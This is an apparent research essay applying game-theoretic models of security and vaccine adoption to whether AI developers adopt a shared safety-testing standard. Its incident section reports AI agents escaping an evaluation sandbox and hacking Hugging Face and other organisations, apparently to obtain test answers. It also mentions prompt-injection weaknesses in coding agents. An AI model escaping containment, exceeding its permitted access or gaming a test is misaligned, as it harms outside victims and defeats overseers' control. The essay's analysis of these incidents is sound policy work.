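At *q* = 0.2, protection never saves an agent more than about 0.19, whatever the others do, so nobody buys it. High adoption becomes possible when *q* drops to about 0.114. The highest equilibrium is then around 94%. It rises to about 96% with slightly better tools, then falls to only 73% with a perfect one. Lelarge and Bolot found this decline by plotting adoption against cost for several values of *q*, and called it counter-intuitive.

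The agents are nevertheless safer with the perfect tool. When *q* falls from 0.1 to 0, the average probability of loss falls by almost half. The risk for those who remain unprotected falls less sharply, from 0.73 to 0.50. With any given tool, each additional adopter reduces the average risk, but the improvement in the tool lowers that risk by more than the loss of adopters raises it.

Better tools also make adoption easier to start. The critical mass falls from 70% at *q* = 0.1 to 31% at *q* = 0.08. Below about *q* = 0.068, zero adoption is no longer an equilibrium, because even a lone adopter saves more than the tool costs. The highest equilibrium also falls here, which it never did in the example of the six developers.

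The effect of improving a tool therefore depends on how many agents already use it. If 94% of agents use the tool with *q* = 0.1, replacing it with a perfect one will reduce the number of users by about a fifth. If nobody uses it, the same replacement will raise adoption to 73%. Anyone who predicts a fall must first show that adoption is already high.

### Why adopters leave

Suppose 94% of agents have the tool with *q* = 0.1 and all of them receive the perfect version overnight. With 94% of agents immune, an infection can hardly spread, and the average probability of loss drops below 0.1%. An adopter now saves only about 0.014, of which 0.01 comes from avoiding direct losses, but the tool still costs 0.5. Adopters leave until the risk has risen enough to make protection worth its price, which happens when adoption has fallen to 73%. If the risk from neighbours had stayed the same, the better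 tool would have raised an adopter's saving from 0.50 to 0.73, and more agents would have wanted it.

This calculation works as a general test. It starts from the current number of adopters, assumes they all have the better tool, and works out what each would save once the risk from others has adjusted. If the saving is less than the cost of adopting, adoption will fall. A survey that asked agents only whether they would like a better tool would miss the adjustment in risk and predict a rise.

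Lelarge and Bolot explain that when the tool is poor, many agents must use it before anyone is reasonably safe, so they have to combine their efforts. As the tool improves, fewer agents need to use it, and some can stop.

Lelarge distinguishes the *total effect*, which is the benefit that one agent's adoption brings to other adopters, from the *marginal effect*, which is the change it causes in other agents' incentive to adopt. The following figures, again for *q* = 0.1, show that the total effect can be positive while the marginal effect is negative.

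| Share adopting | Risk if unprotected | Risk if protected | Saving from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 87% | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 94% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Each additional adopter makes both protected and unprotected agents safer. Until adoption reaches 87%, protected agents gain more, so the benefit of adopting grows and adoption decisions are strategic complements. This explains why adoption tips at a critical mass of 70%. Beyond 87%, unprotected agents gain more, so the benefit of adopting shrinks and the decisions become strategic substitutes. The same tool can therefore also produce free-riding, which explains why adoption stops at 94%.

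Lelarge calls the reduction in unprotected agents' risk a public externality and the reduction in protected agents' risk a private one. Only the difference between the two affects the decision to adopt. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) describes the same conflict for anti-malware software, where installing it helps others but reduces what they would gain by installing it themselves.

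The earlier argument that a better standard can't reduce the highest equilibrium doesn't apply here, because adoption decisions can be substitutes and a better tool can make adopting less attractive. At zero adoption, replacing a tool with *q* = 0.1 with a perfect one raises the saving from 0.36 to 0.99, but at 94% adoption it cuts the saving from 0.50 to 0.014.

### Too few adopters

Although losses fall as the tool improves, the agents still buy too little protection. Lelarge proves that, at any given cost, a planner maximising the whole population's welfare would choose more adopters than the market does, whether or not there is a critical mass. Agents buy too little because they ignore the protection they provide to others.

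In the example with a perfect tool, the planner would choose adoption of about 82% instead of 73%. The increase would cut the average probability of loss from 13.7% to about 1.3%, because with so many agents immune, each infection would cause less than one more on average, and outbreaks would soon die out. After the cost of protection, the average agent would be about 15% better off.

Adoption can therefore fall even when safety improves, and there can still be too few adopters. Seeing 73% adoption after a tool has improved doesn't mean the improvement backfired, though it would still be better if more developers adopted the standard.

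### What the tool protects against

A better tool doesn't reduce adoption if it only prevents an agent's own failures. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of protection by what each covers.

*Self protection* covers only the agent's own, or intrinsic, risk. For example, an airport that scans bags only when passengers first check in relies on other airports to have scanned the bags of passengers in transit. Similarly, two-factor authentication keeps an intruder from logging in to an email account directly, but it doesn't help if the user opens an infected attachment from a friend. *Total protection*, such as a vaccine or ordinary antivirus software, covers both intrinsic risk and risk from neighbours. *Networked-risk protection* covers only risk from neighbours. Condoms, for example, protect against infected partners but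 not against a contaminated hospital syringe.

In Leduc and Momot's model, agents know how many neighbours they have but not how the rest of the network is connected. With self protection, adoption decisions are strategic complements, and there may be several equilibria. Agents with few neighbours adopt first, because an agent with many neighbours will probably catch a failure from one of them anyway. With the other two kinds of protection, decisions are strategic substitutes, there is a single equilibrium, and the best-connected agents adopt. The agents that could spread a failure most widely therefore tend to adopt total protection but not self protection.

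Under their Proposition 7, better self protection raises investment or leaves it unchanged, and neighbours become safer both because the tool is better and because more agents may have it. Under the same proposition, better total or networked-risk protection lowers investment or leaves it unchanged, but neighbours still become safer.

The claim that investment never rises in the second case is too broad. Nobody pays for a tool that blocks nothing, so when a useless tool becomes useful, investment can only go up. The mistake in the proof is the assumption that an agent facing a given level of risk makes the same choice as before, even though the better tool now saves it more. Investment can fall only once the tool is already fairly good. The conclusion that neighbours become safer doesn't depend on this step and still holds.

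In a separate model of vaccination, uptake rises and then falls as the vaccine becomes more effective. *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011) assumes that a vaccine either works completely or not at all for each person. People compare its cost with the risk of infection and copy those who do better. In one example, each patient would infect two others if nobody were immune, and the vaccine costs a fifth as much as an infection. Nobody gets vaccinated if the vaccine works 40% of the time. Uptake reaches 43% when it works 70% of the time, then declines to 38% when it always works. Across these three cases, the proportion of people who ever catch the disease falls from 50% to 20%, and then to 12.5%.

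Infections keep falling for quite a general reason. If some people get vaccinated and others don't, the two choices must be equally good, so the chance that the vaccine works multiplied by the risk to an unvaccinated person must equal the vaccine's relative cost. If the vaccine becomes more likely to work, the risk to an unvaccinated person must therefore fall. Wu and colleagues show that the proportion of people who are effectively immune rises with the vaccine's quality whenever greater immunity reduces the risk to everyone else, whatever the exact relationship between immunity and risk.

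### Imperfect tools without tipping

Leduc and Momot, and Wu and colleagues, find a single outcome even for imperfect protection, whereas Lelarge and Bolot's imperfect tool at *q* = 0.1 has a critical mass of 70%. The results differ because the tools fail in different ways. A vaccine that works completely in 70% of people removes 70% of their risk whether that risk is high or low, so it helps most when the disease is widespread. With Lelarge and Bolot's tool, each infected contact has a separate chance of infecting a protected agent. An agent with one infected neighbour has a 10% chance of infection, but an agent with ten has a chance of about 65%. The tool is least useful when infection is most common, so nobody wants to adopt it first.

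*Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (2024) also proves that a model with partially effective protection has only one stationary equilibrium, in this case for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. An imperfect tool therefore doesn't prove that there will be tipping. It also matters whether the tool becomes less effective with repeated exposure. A test set that misses a tenth of an AI model's dangerous abilities regardless of the model's surroundings would resemble the vaccine. One that fails more often as problems come from more sources would resemble Lelarge and Bolot's tool.

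### When a better tool makes things worse

Lower adoption may not go with lower risk if agents have a stronger form of protection to abandon. *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) models people who choose between a perfect vaccine, doing nothing, and cheaper precautions, such as wearing a mask, that succeed only some of the time. In simulations on a square grid, raising the success rate of the precautions from about 0.3 to 0.4 made the epidemic larger and left people worse off overall. The same pattern appeared on several other kinds of network.

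People had switched from the vaccine to the precautions. Suppose the vaccine costs 0.4, the precautions cost 0.1 and succeed with probability *δ*, and an infection costs 1. Someone who takes precautions has an expected cost of 0.1 + (1 − *δ*) × *ω*, where *ω* is the risk of infection for a person without immunity. If both measures are in use, this must equal the vaccine's cost of 0.4, so *ω* = 0.3/(1 − *δ*). Raising *δ* from 0.25 to 0.4 therefore raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.5. As the precautions improve, people will rely on them at a higher risk, so more people skip the vaccine until the risk reaches that level. Once nobody takes the vaccine, further improvements reduce the epidemic again.

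In this case adoption of the improved tool rises while safety falls, the reverse of Lelarge and Bolot's result. Counting adopters would therefore hide a deterioration in safety here and an improvement in their model.

### Conditions for a fall

The effect of a better tool also depends on its cost. In Lelarge and Bolot's example, if protection costs 0.3 of the loss, switching from a tool with *q* = 0.1 to a perfect one reduces adoption from 98% to 77%. If it costs 0.8, the same change raises adoption from zero to 60%, because the worse tool never saves more than 0.54, so nobody buys it. If it costs less than 0.01, avoiding direct losses is reason enough for everyone to buy the perfect tool, so nobody free-rides.

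A lower price could in principle prevent adoption from falling, but it might have to drop a long way, from 0.5 to about 0.014 to keep 94% of agents using the perfect tool. The fall also depends on adopters being able to stop using the tool. An agent that has bought permanent protection won't leave when the risk falls, although newcomers may decide not to buy, so adoption would decline only as the population turned over.

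| Condition for a fall | If it doesn't hold | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The tool blocks at least some harm from others' failures | A better tool raises adoption or leaves it unchanged | Depends on the tool; vaccines and antivirus software qualify |
| Non-adopters share in the safety that adopters create | Nobody can free-ride | Herd immunity is a real example |
| Agents respond to lower risk by dropping protection | Adoption holds up despite the lower risk | Studies of vaccination support the motive, among others |
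| Many agents already use the tool | There are few or no adopters to lose | Can be checked directly |
| After the improvement, the saving at current adoption is below the cost | Adoption holds steady or rises | Theory and simulation only |

Non-adopters clearly benefit from herd immunity. *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* explains that a person's risk of infection generally falls as more of the community gets vaccinated, whether or not that person does. The evidence on how people respond is more mixed. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* finds empirical and experimental support for the idea that people free-ride on others' vaccination, but also that trust, social norms, official mandates and misinformation influence them. It adds that some vaccination decisions are better described as coordination problems, in which case higher uptake would encourage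 more people to get vaccinated.

That evidence concerns how people respond to what others do, not how they respond to a better vaccine. Lelarge and Bolot, Leduc and Momot, and Wu and colleagues derive the fall in adoption after an improvement mathematically, but none of them documents a real population that gave up protection because it had become more effective. A real fall would also depend on what people believe. Wu and colleagues note that people answering questionnaires often underestimate how effective a vaccine is. If agents don't notice that a tool has improved, or that the risk around them has dropped, they may keep using it.

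Besides the question of what corresponds to contagion among AI developers, applying these models to them raises a further difficulty. Lelarge and Bolot's results describe very large networks, and Leduc and Momot warn that their own assumption that an agent's neighbours fail independently may be unrealistic in small or dense networks. Half a dozen companies that use similar methods and watch one another closely form a small, dense network. The direction of each effect may well carry over to such a group, but percentages such as 94% and 73% won't.

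## Whose failures harm whom among AI developers

The security models apply to AI developers only if one company's failure harms another. This harm mostly can't spread the way a virus spreads between computers. But a disaster at one developer could turn the public and regulators against all of them, an attack on one model could work on others, or one developer's agents could break into another organisation.

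In each case, protection is strong if following the shared standard reduces the harm a developer suffers from a *rival's* failure. Better tools can lower uptake only when protection is strong and many developers have already adopted the standard.

### A disaster that hurts everyone

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. Customers often find it easier to judge an industry than a particular company's product. This applies more to businesses, which struggle to foresee the risks of a complex AI system, than to consumers, who can read reviews and error rankings. A developer that cuts corners therefore keeps the savings while its competitors bear part of the damage.

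Trout's main evidence comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a backlash hurt the US industry's profits and slowed its expansion. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no accident. American plant owners came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They did this only after Three Mile Island, although a 1975 law had already made them share the cost of each other's largest accidents, so a shared stake may not be enough to make companies cooperate. Applying this evidence to AI is an argument by analogy, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that AI has had no comparable accident.

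Such a backlash would make adopting the standard more valuable to a developer when its rivals have adopted it too. Suppose each of six developers has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, following the standard halves that chance, and a single disaster costs every developer its whole stake in the industry. If none of its five rivals has adopted, a developer has an 18% chance of losing its stake through a rival's failure, and adopting saves it 1.6% of its stake on average. If all five have adopted, adopting saves it 1.8%, because a rival's failure is less likely to wipe out its stake anyway.

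The decisions are therefore complements, but only weakly. Zero and universal adoption are both equilibria only if the cost of adopting is between 1.6% and 1.8% of the stake. The effect would be much stronger if disasters were common. If each developer had a 40% chance of causing one, and the standard halved that chance, the saving from adopting would rise from 1.6% of the stake when no other developer adopts to 6.6% when all the others do. When disasters are rare, tipping is more likely to come from benefits such as comparable test results than from fear of a backlash.

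### Sharing the risk of catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme case in which a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and in the main example faster progress is more dangerous. With three labs, each contributes a third of the danger. A lab that slows down alone therefore removes only a third as much danger as all three would by slowing down together, but it delays its own profits by just as much.

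Gan measures this problem by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce danger to be justified. Danger here means cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would require a reduction of at least 0.25 percentage points. Labs choosing separately would require 0.75 points, because each counts only a third of the reduction. Competition for a commercial prize that an earlier arrival is more likely to win raises the requirement to 8.3 points.

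In this example, racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without the prize, the chance is 12%, and under the common rule it is 6%. The prize accounts for 91% of the extra risk if it is removed before the shared danger, but 39% if it is removed afterwards. All these figures describe a scenario, and the 75% is a forecasting group's judgement. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the prize accounts for less than half of the extra risk on average.

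Gan's equations also imply that when labs share a danger, caution by one doesn't necessarily make the others more cautious. Delay reduces the profits that a lab will receive only if nobody causes a catastrophe. When rivals become safer, the benefit of caution and the cost of delay grow in the same proportion, so without the prize a lab's best speed doesn't depend on its rivals' speed. By contrast, a developer pays for staff time and computing power whether or not there is a catastrophe. The slight complementarity in the six-developer example depends on this kind of upfront cost, and would disappear if the main cost of the standard were a later launch.

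Gan holds the share of computing power spent on safety fixed, so the model can't predict whether labs would adopt a standard, but it does show how they might respond to better tools. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, however, the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

### When adopters escape the backlash

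Regulators and customers might instead spare developers that follow the standard when a rival causes a disaster, perhaps because an auditor has checked their work. An adopter would then lose its stake only if it caused a disaster itself, while non-adopters would still suffer from a rival's disaster. The table extends the six-developer example to this case and to perfect tools, which prevent an adopter from ever causing a disaster.

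| Who suffers from a rival's disaster | Tools | Saving if no rival has adopted (% of stake) | Saving if all rivals have adopted (% of stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Ordinary | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | Perfect | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Non-adopters only | Ordinary | 19.7 | 11.2 |
| Non-adopters only | Perfect | 21.7 | 4.0 |

Adoption is far more attractive if the backlash spares adopters, but the decisions also become strategic substitutes, meaning that each developer gains less from adopting as more of its rivals adopt. If adopting costs 10% of the stake, nobody adopts when the backlash hits everyone. When it spares adopters, all six developers adopt with ordinary tools but only four adopt with perfect ones, because the last two then face little risk from their rivals. The chance of a disaster somewhere in the industry still falls, from 11.4% with ordinary tools to 7.8% with perfect ones.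 Better tools would reduce uptake but improve safety, as in Lelarge and Bolot's model. If adopting cost less than 4% of the stake, all six would adopt with either kind of tool.

A standard could provide this kind of protection without a change in the law. Trout suggests that insurers can act as independent quality assurance for customers who can't judge AI products themselves, and a standard with public, comparable results could do the same. The more clearly it separated careful developers from careless ones, the less its adopters would suffer for a rival's mistakes. An informative standard could therefore attract more developers at first and make free-riding more likely later.

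A simpler possibility is that only the developer at fault suffers. Adopting the standard would then save a developer 2% of the stake with ordinary tools and 4% with perfect ones, whatever its rivals did, so liability would produce neither tipping nor free-riding.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 gives some indication of which case applies. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) takes its figure of roughly 700 from an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

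Hugging Face was harmed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. The company also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers instead. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to help build defences. TechSpot reports that he isn't suing.

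OpenAI was also harmed. It stopped training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California sued in November, seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified (quoted in Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

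That objection suggests that the legal response targeted the developer at fault, not the whole industry. Rivals were still somewhat affected. The blog Onyx Digital reports that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. According to the Center for AI Safety, members of Congress called for action to prevent similar incidents, and any resulting law could bind every developer.

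These effects are hard to separate from those of the rivals' own failures. The legal-technology organisation EDRM (2026) notes that within three weeks, disclosures had also implicated models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI in unauthorised or out-of-scope activity during cybersecurity tests. EDRM regards these as distinct failures rather than one escape repeated four times. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Some of the harm to Anthropic therefore came from having to deal with its own incidents.

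So far the break-in fits the case in which a failure harms the developer at fault and its victim. But this evidence only shows what authorities and companies did. It doesn't measure whether rivals lost customers or investment. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island could also provoke a much broader reaction.

### Shared weaknesses and outside victims

Developers can also be vulnerable to the same attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, a technique that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A standard that tests for such attacks can protect an adopter even if attackers first developed them against a rival's model, provided the adopter fixes the weaknesses the tests reveal.

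Protection is therefore strong, but its effect on other developers depends on how attackers respond. If most models resist a method, attackers may stop developing it, which would make unprotected models safer too and let their developers free-ride. Or attackers may concentrate on the few models that remain vulnerable, which would give their developers more reason to adopt. The analysis of 78 studies measures how widespread the weakness is but doesn't cover how attackers respond when some developers fix it.

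Shared testing could also create a common weakness. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its own incidents, and a later Willison post about Google's notes that the testing company Irregular had been involved in incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This doesn't show that Irregular caused them, and EDRM's reading suggests it didn't cause the earlier ones. But if a standard required everyone to use the same testing environment, a flaw in it could affect every adopter and no one else, which would give developers a reason not to adopt the standard.

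When agents harm outside organisations, adopting the standard does little to protect a developer from its rivals, because testing its own models doesn't keep another company's agents out of its systems. Most of the known victims weren't rival labs. PBS reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. ControlPlane, a security firm, also lists a public code-execution service and the Python Package Index, a widely used software library. Developers may depend on these services, but following an evaluation standard wouldn't protect them from an outage. The harm to outsiders is a reason for more testing than developers would choose themselves, but it doesn't make one developer's decision to adopt depend on another's.

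The table applies Leduc and Momot's distinction between protection against one's own failures and protection against others'.

| How a rival's failure could cause harm | Does adopting shield the developer? | Effect of rivals' adoption on the incentive to adopt | Effect of better tools on uptake | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash against the whole industry | No | Strengthens it, slightly if disasters are rare | Rises or stays the same | Analogy with nuclear power |
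| Backlash that spares adopters | Yes | Weakens it | Can fall if uptake is already high | Argument only |
| Penalties only for the developer at fault | No shield needed | None | Rises or stays the same | Response to the July break-in so far |
| Attack methods that work on several models | Yes, if it fixes what it finds | Weakens it if attackers give up; strengthens it if they switch targets | Can fall if attackers give up; otherwise rises or stays the same | Studies measure the weakness, not the attackers' response |
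| Agents that break into other organisations | No | Little or none | Rises or stays the same | Documented incidents, mostly with victims outside the labs |

### Learning from published results

Knowledge spreads differently from harm. A developer that doesn't follow the standard can still fix weaknesses that a rival has published, and can use the rival's published test methods privately without reporting anything.

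Useful knowledge can pass between rivals without a shared standard. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents, the earliest from April. So the warning increased Anthropic's checking. A published finding replaces a competitor's testing only if it shows what to fix, and one that only shows where to look can make testing more worthwhile.

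Suppose following the standard costs each of two developers 4 and reveals flaws worth 10 to fix. If one publishes its findings, the other can get half of that value without testing. Adopting would bring it the remaining 5, which is more than the cost, so both adopt. Now suppose a better tool finds flaws worth 12 and explains them so clearly that a competitor can get 80% of the value by reading the report. Adopting would then add only 2.4, which is less than the cost, so one developer adopts and the other relies on its report.

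Uptake has halved, but the total value of the flaws fixed has risen from 20 to 21.6. The developer that only reads is slightly less safe, because it now fixes flaws worth 9.6 instead of 10. Uptake fell because the findings became easier to reuse. If the tool had found more flaws but competitors could still get only half the value by reading, both developers would have kept testing.

Trout expects developers to do too little exploratory safety research for a similar reason. The work has high upfront costs, and its results are mostly ideas and software, which competitors can copy more easily than physical assets. Economists have documented such spillovers for intangible assets in general, but Trout infers rather than measures the shortfall in AI safety research.

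Gan shows that publication can also help by weakening the incentive to join a dangerous capability race. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead by racing, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This benefit doesn't carry over to safety findings, because labs with less to gain from safety testing may leave some tests undone.

Competitors can free-ride only on what developers publish, and developers keep much private. Google knew about its own incidents in July, according to Willison, but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The September 2026 White House accord may not change this much because, as Gan notes, it doesn't require companies to publish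 audit results.

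## Other ways better tools can lower uptake

Lelarge and Bolot's result depends on contagion, where one developer's failure can harm another, but uptake of a shared standard can fall without it. A company's own tests may become good enough that it no longer needs the standard, or the shared test may become so sensitive that the company expects to fail it. A converter between standards can lead developers to adopt a rival one, and news of a better version can make them delay adoption.

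### Better in-house tests

Farrell and Klemperer set the value of staying out at zero when they model a single network product. The alternative has no network, so its value doesn't depend on how many people adopt the product. This simplification works as long as the alternative doesn't change. For AI developers, the alternative is in-house testing, which better tools improve. If new tools add 4 to what a developer gets from relying on its own tests, the standard has to be worth 4 more to that developer for it to adopt, just as if the burden of following the standard had risen by 4.

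The table applies this to the six developers from earlier, with costs from 3 to 8 and a standard of quality *v* = 2. Every developer's outside option rises by the same amount.

| Rise in outside option | Equilibria | If one of six adopters drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2 and 6 | Adoption returns to six |
| 1 | 0, 3 and 6 | Adoption returns to six |
| 2 | 0, 4 and 6 | Adoption returns to six |
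| 3 | 0, 5 and 6 | Adoption stays at five |
| 4 | 0 and 6 | Adoption falls to zero |
| 5 | 0 | Adoption was already falling to zero |

The number of adopters stays at six in every row until the last, where it falls to zero. At a rise of 5, the developer with the highest cost needs a benefit of 13 but gets 12, so it leaves. The remaining five then get 10 each, which is too little for two of them. Once those two leave, the last three get 6 each, but even the one with the lowest cost needs 8. The warning sign is the middle equilibrium, which climbs from two adopters to five while uptake stays at six. If developers count only the *other* adopters, the collapse comes sooner, and full adoption survives a rise of 2 but not a rise of 3.

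Uptake collapses in this way only if everyone's in-house tools improve. If the developer with a cost of 8 builds a private test suite that raises its outside option by 5, that developer leaves. The other five still get 10 each, more than any of them needs, so they stay. A tool that anyone can buy therefore threatens the standard more than an equally good tool that one company keeps to itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on their own evaluations when they tested each other's models, as one would expect of companies with good tools, though they had no common standard to abandon.

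Many tools also lower the cost of following the standard, which is the main reason to doubt that better tools will make developers abandon it. If a tool raises the value of the outside option by 5 but cuts the cost of following the standard by 1, full adoption just survives. A cost cut of 5 would cancel the gain to the outside option, and any larger cut would make the standard easier to launch. The virology grader described earlier would help both kinds of testing, but one that handled only a single company's private question format would improve only that company's outside option. So the first question about a new tool is whether developers can use it to produce the results the standard requires.

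### Fear of failing

Suppose that passing a shared test is worth 10 to a developer, failing costs it 40 in delay and lost business, and running the test costs 1. There is a 30% chance that its model has a serious flaw. The test catches a flaw with probability *s* and never fails a sound model. The developer therefore fails with probability 0.3*s*, and its expected gain from taking the test is

10 × (1 − 0.3*s*) − 40 × 0.3*s* − 1 = 9 − 15*s*.

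At *s* = 0.5 the gain is 1.5, so the developer takes the test. At *s* = 0.8 the gain is −3, so the developer doesn't take it, even though the test is now more useful to everyone else. The gain reaches zero at *s* = 0.6.

False alarms lower the expected gain further, from −3 to −6.5 if the sharper test also fails a tenth of sound models. But the example assumes that an undetected flaw does the developer no harm. If the developer would later lose 12.5 from such a flaw, it breaks even at *s* = 0.8, and if it would lose 50, the test's sensitivity doesn't affect its decision. However, it can get the same early warning by running the test privately, so fear of a later incident is a good reason to test but a much weaker reason to do so under a standard that requires publication.

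A sharper test may also make a pass worth more. At *s* = 0.8, the developer takes the test if a pass is worth at least 14. Whether it is worth that much depends on what customers pay for. A model that passes the weaker test has an 82% chance of being sound, compared with 92% for one that passes the sharper test. If customers pay in proportion to this probability, the value of a pass rises only from 10 to 11.2, and the developer still doesn't take the test. But customers may pay only for the increase over the 70% chance they would give an untested model. That increase grows from 12 percentage points to 22, which raises the value of a pass from 10 to about 18 and makes the sharper test more attractive than the weaker one. Customers who refuse to buy without strong evidence are closer to this second case than customers who would buy the model anyway.

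The rules on disclosure matter as much as the test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that a seller will avoid testing only if the law requires it to disclose the results. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller gains nothing by not testing. Buyers can't assume this under compulsory disclosure, because a seller that had tested would have had to disclose the result.

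Their result concerns disclosure rules, not sensitivity, but the two interact in the example. If the developer could see its result before deciding whether to publish, and nobody treated silence as a bad sign, its expected gain at *s* = 0.8 would be 6.6 instead of −3. A shared standard that requires members to report every result takes away that choice, while developers who stay out can still test in private. Developers fear failing because they would have to publish the result, and a more sensitive test increases that fear.

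In theory, silence should hurt developers who stay out. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) describes the classic "unravelling" argument, in which even a company with bad news discloses it to prove that the news isn't worse. In practice, people seem to be less suspicious of silence than this argument assumes. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. California's allegation that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public fits this pattern, though it concerns incidents during testing, not test scores.

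*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives applicants' fear of failing as one reason why certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret. With secrecy, outsiders can't tell a developer that failed from one that never applied. In the example, the developer would accept the sharper test if secrecy meant it would lose 27.5 by failing instead of 40.

### When bad products drop out

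So far we have assumed that the developer doesn't know whether its model is flawed. A developer with good in-house tests may have a fair idea, and if so, a sharper test deters some developers and attracts others. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, model sellers who know the quality of their own products and buyers who don't. In their model, the test never rejects a good product but passes some bad ones.

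Suppose that of every 100 sellers, 40 have a good product, worth 1 to buyers, and 60 have a bad one, worth nothing. Sellers of good products can keep them instead, and the value they get from doing so is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applying for a certificate costs 0.2. Sellers of bad products apply until they just break even, so the price of a certified product multiplied by their chance of passing must equal 0.2. If the test catches half of bad products, the price is 0.4. Sellers of good products then get 0.2 after paying for the certificate, so the fifth of them who value keeping their product at less than 0.2 apply. Bouvard and Levy's formulas give the following numbers of applicants per 100 sellers.

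| Share of bad products that the test catches | Good sellers applying | Bad sellers applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 70% | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| 75% | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 80% | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Uptake rises and then falls as the test improves. At first, the better test attracts even sellers of bad products, because a certificate brings a higher price and more good sellers have one. *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994) likewise finds that a small gain in accuracy can raise the expected profits of lower-quality sellers. Beyond a certain point, sellers of bad products become too likely to fail the test, and they leave faster than good sellers join.

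Total uptake is the same in the top and bottom rows, but three quarters of the applicants have a bad product in one row and none do in the other. Bouvard and Levy show that society gains from greater accuracy throughout, because only good products create value when sold. In their model, a fall in uptake is therefore not a loss to society if it happens because sellers of bad products drop out. This may not carry over to AI, because a developer that avoids the test may release its system anyway, whereas a seller in Bouvard and Levy's model can sell nothing without a certificate.

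### Strict and lenient certifiers

A developer that dislikes a strict test may find an easier one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) study people who need to persuade others to adopt an idea or product and can choose who certifies it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users.

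Suppose the same developer can choose between a lenient certifier, whose test has a sensitivity of 0.5, and a strict one, whose test has a sensitivity of 0.8. A pass from the lenient certifier is worth 10, which gives the developer an expected gain of 1.5. Without an alternative, the developer would accept the strict test once a strict pass was worth 14, but with the lenient certifier available, a strict pass has to be worth 15.9. Between these two values, the developer still gets its model tested, but it chooses the lenient certifier over the strict one, which lowers uptake of the strict standard.

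Lerner and Tirole find that owners of more attractive offerings choose certifiers that are friendlier to them, because users need less persuading. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao and colleagues examined the procedures of real standard-setting bodies and found that better standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to their sponsors. The AI developers with the strongest reputations may therefore be the hardest to recruit to a strict standard, and an outsider shouldn't assume that a company with a lenient certificate has something to hide.

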